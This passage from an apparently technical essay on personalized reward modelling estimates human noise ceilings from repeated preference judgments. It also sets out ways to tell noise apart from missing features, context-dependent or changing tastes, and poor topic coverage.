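Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of those 44 changes to exchanges where people have no real preference, such as greetings. A dataset with many such exchanges will have a low noise ceiling, even if its participants have firm preferences about everything else. Clear criteria can raise the ceiling. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters who followed written rules for choosing the better of two annotations were 90.5% self-consistent.

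Accuracy can reach 100% for simulated users whose choices come from fixed weights, but the ceiling may be lower for users played by a language model, because its choices can be inconsistent. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), simulated judges mostly repeated their choices 13 hours later, but rewording the description of one persona raised the share of judgments that depended on the order of the responses from 49% to 73%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that three language models often disagreed with their own earlier ratings of chatbot responses. Their self-agreement was 0.27 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is usually considered good.

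### A lower limit for Reddit TLDR

None of these studies measures the noise ceiling on the comparisons in PRISM, Reddit TLDR or Chatbot Arena. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people rarely judge the same response twice in widely used preference datasets. Dong and colleagues give no consistency figure for Reddit TLDR, but guess that human consistency is no higher than 90%.

We can still work out a lower limit, because people agree with themselves, on average, at least as often as they agree with each other. If two people pick response A with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the average rate at which they repeat their own choices exceeds the rate at which they agree with each other by exactly (p₁ − p₂)².

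According to Dong and colleagues' figures, all five Reddit TLDR workers agreed on 51% of pairs, one worker dissented on 22%, and two dissented on 27%. Two workers chosen at random would agree on 75% of pairs (0.51 + 0.22 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.4), so the average noise ceiling for these workers is at least 75%. The best personalized model reached 68%, so at least 7 points of its shortfall come from something other than noise. This assumes that all five workers judged every pair, which fits the reported rates at which they matched the majority.

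### Repeating moral choices

The largest repeated-choice study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers analyzed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

Participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The share of answers that match a person's usual one directly estimates the noise ceiling, so the ceiling here is about 80–94%. The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high, because a person's usual answer is partly due to chance. Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would match their own majority answer 66% of the time on average.

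In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked smaller groups the same questions in ten sessions. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time. The standard deviation of this rate between people was about 15 percentage points, so some people hardly ever changed their answers and others changed them often.

Keswani and colleagues found that people were less consistent when the choice was difficult, when they considered more of the patients' features, and when they took longer to decide. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable group. A noise ceiling averaged over everyone can therefore be too high for one person and too low for another.

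The accuracy ceiling may also rise with practice. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people became more consistent about morally equivalent cases when they could judge them again.

### Signs of other causes

If accuracy levels off well below the noise ceiling, something else is holding it back. Repeated questions also help to identify what that is:

| Cause of the plateau | Repeat agreement | What raises accuracy |
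|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Low, even within one sitting | Nothing, for the same comparisons |
| Missing features | High | New features |
| Tastes that depend on the topic | High | Different weights for different topics |
| Tastes that depend on mood | High within a sitting, lower on other days | Information about the person's current situation |
| Tastes that change | Falls as the gap between answers grows | More weight on recent comparisons |
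| Poor coverage | High | Comparisons on the missing topics |

Several causes can occur together, so real results will be less clear than the table.

### Tastes the model can't express

If the model lacks a feature for something the person cares about, such as humor, accuracy levels off once the model has found the best weights for the features it has.

In Personalized RewardBench, reward models level off at 70–75% accuracy when they have no information about the person asking. When Ma and colleagues supplied the list of what that person wanted, accuracy rose to 98–99%, so noise was not the limit. The benchmark's design exaggerates the gap, and the plateau appears across different models, not as one person provides more comparisons. Still, the result shows that missing information can look like a limit set by noise.

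To test for missing features, a developer can check the model's accuracy on the comparisons that a person answered the same way twice. Suppose the person gives the same answer to 82% of repeated comparisons. On those, a model at the noise ceiling would be correct 99% of the time if the person is equally reliable on every comparison, and 89% if they are certain about some and guess on others. A model that is correct on only 75% is missing something the person cares about.

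The developer can then read the consistent answers that the model got wrong. If many of them involve humor, adding a feature for humor should raise accuracy on new comparisons. This test needs a large support set because an extra feature can reduce accuracy when the person has made only ten comparisons.

The model may also have suitable features that are badly trained. In that case, more comparisons from other people could help even if more comparisons from this person don't. On Reddit TLDR, the shared model for five workers was still improving between 10,000 and 35,000 training comparisons, so there may be more to learn even though results were flat between 50 and 150 comparisons per worker.

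### Tastes that depend on the situation

Suppose someone always wants short answers about programming and long answers about history. They make the same choice every time a comparison is repeated, so their noise ceiling is 100%. But if the two topics are equally common and the answers differ only in length, a model with a single weight on length can't do better than chance. The model needs a weight that depends on the topic, which it can infer from the prompt.

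Mood is harder to account for because the prompt may not reveal it. Suppose someone prefers short answers 90% of the time on busy days and 10% of the time on calm days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. If we ask them the same question twice on one day, their answers match 82% of the time, compared with 50% on two randomly chosen days. A model that is told which kind of day it is can reach 90% accuracy, but without that information it can't do better than 50%.

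The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often didn't want their personal information to affect the answer. When the language model was told to use that information where relevant, they preferred the personalized response 39% of the time and the other one 42% of the time. When it was encouraged to use the information wherever possible, they preferred the personalized response 35% of the time and the other one 49%. Some of the personalized responses may have used the information badly, but a detail that helps with one question can also distract from another.

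A developer can test whether tastes depend on the topic by fitting a person's weights on one topic and measuring accuracy on that topic and on another. Everyone's preferences are harder to predict on some topics, so the developer should compare the gain over the population model, not the raw accuracy.

PRISM-X also had participants discuss their emotional wellbeing, a topic that wasn't in the original dataset. They preferred the models trained on PRISM ratings by about as much as they did on the familiar topics. However, the extra benefit of a person's own ratings was too small to show whether individual tastes carry over to a new topic.

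### Tastes that change over time

Old comparisons become less useful if a person's tastes change. A model can adapt by giving them less weight, but this limits how much it can learn. If it halves a comparison's weight after every 50 new ones, even an endless history is worth only about 144 equally weighted comparisons. Accuracy then levels off, however many more the person makes.

Stated preferences for AI behavior seem fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. But it is easy to agree with your own earlier description, and people can keep the same general preferences while changing which responses they choose.

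Keswani and colleagues found that people's choices changed slightly within two weeks. They fitted a separate model to each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). For the 153 least stable people, a model trained on one session became less accurate as they answered more questions in later sessions. The decline was statistically significant for three of the four sessions used for training.

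Some participants increasingly relied on the one feature they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell whether these people had thought the problem through or were tired. A developer would want to follow a change that came from thought and ignore one that came from fatigue, but the choices alone can look the same in both cases.

A developer can test whether a person's choices have changed over time by training two models on the same number of comparisons, one on recent choices and one on older ones, and comparing how accurately they predict the person's latest choices. If the model trained on recent choices is more accurate, the person's tastes may have changed, or they may only have started asking about different things. Repeating some old questions helps distinguish the two, because a change of topic doesn't affect how someone answers them.

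Removing choices that contradict a person's profile can hide real changes in taste. Hawat and colleagues distinguish noise in recommender data from both outside influences and serendipity, in which someone unexpectedly enjoys something new. The first few choices after a real change look like mistakes because the model was fitted to the old tastes.

### Comparisons that don't cover later prompts

Suppose a person's first 30 comparisons are all about recipes, and the two responses in each comparison are equally formal. These comparisons give the model no information about how formal this person likes answers to be, so its weight on formality stays at the population average. Another 30 like them wouldn't change that, just as another month of similar payments added little in the Alipay data. When the person starts asking for help with job applications, where formality matters, the personalized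 model predicts their preferences about formality no better than the population model does.

When a model trained on comparisons about recipes does badly on job applications, the cause may be poor coverage or tastes that depend on the topic. To find out which, the developer can collect some comparisons about job applications, then fit one set of weights to both topics together and a separate set to each topic. If the shared weights predict new choices on both topics as well as the separate ones, the person's tastes are the same and the first comparisons were too narrow. If the separate weights do clearly better, the person wants different things from the two kinds of answer.

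The model's uncertainty can show that the earlier comparisons cover a new topic poorly, even before the person makes any choices on that topic. PReF's formula for selecting questions gives a high value to pairs that differ in ways the earlier comparisons didn't cover. If most of a person's new prompts produce such pairs, a few questions on the new topic will probably help more than many on the old one.

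### How many repeated questions it takes

Measuring one person's noise ceiling takes many repeated questions. If someone's true rate of giving the same answer twice is 75%, 100 repeated questions estimate that rate with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Few chatbot users would answer that many questions a second time, and new questions would usually reveal more about their tastes.

Average repeat agreement across a dataset is much easier to measure. If each of PRISM's 1,500 participants had answered four comparisons twice, the 6,000 repeats would have given the average to within about a point. If agreement were 75%, the noise ceiling could be anywhere from 75% to 85%, but even the lower figure would show that noise isn't keeping current models near 65%. Asking some of the questions four times would narrow the range further.
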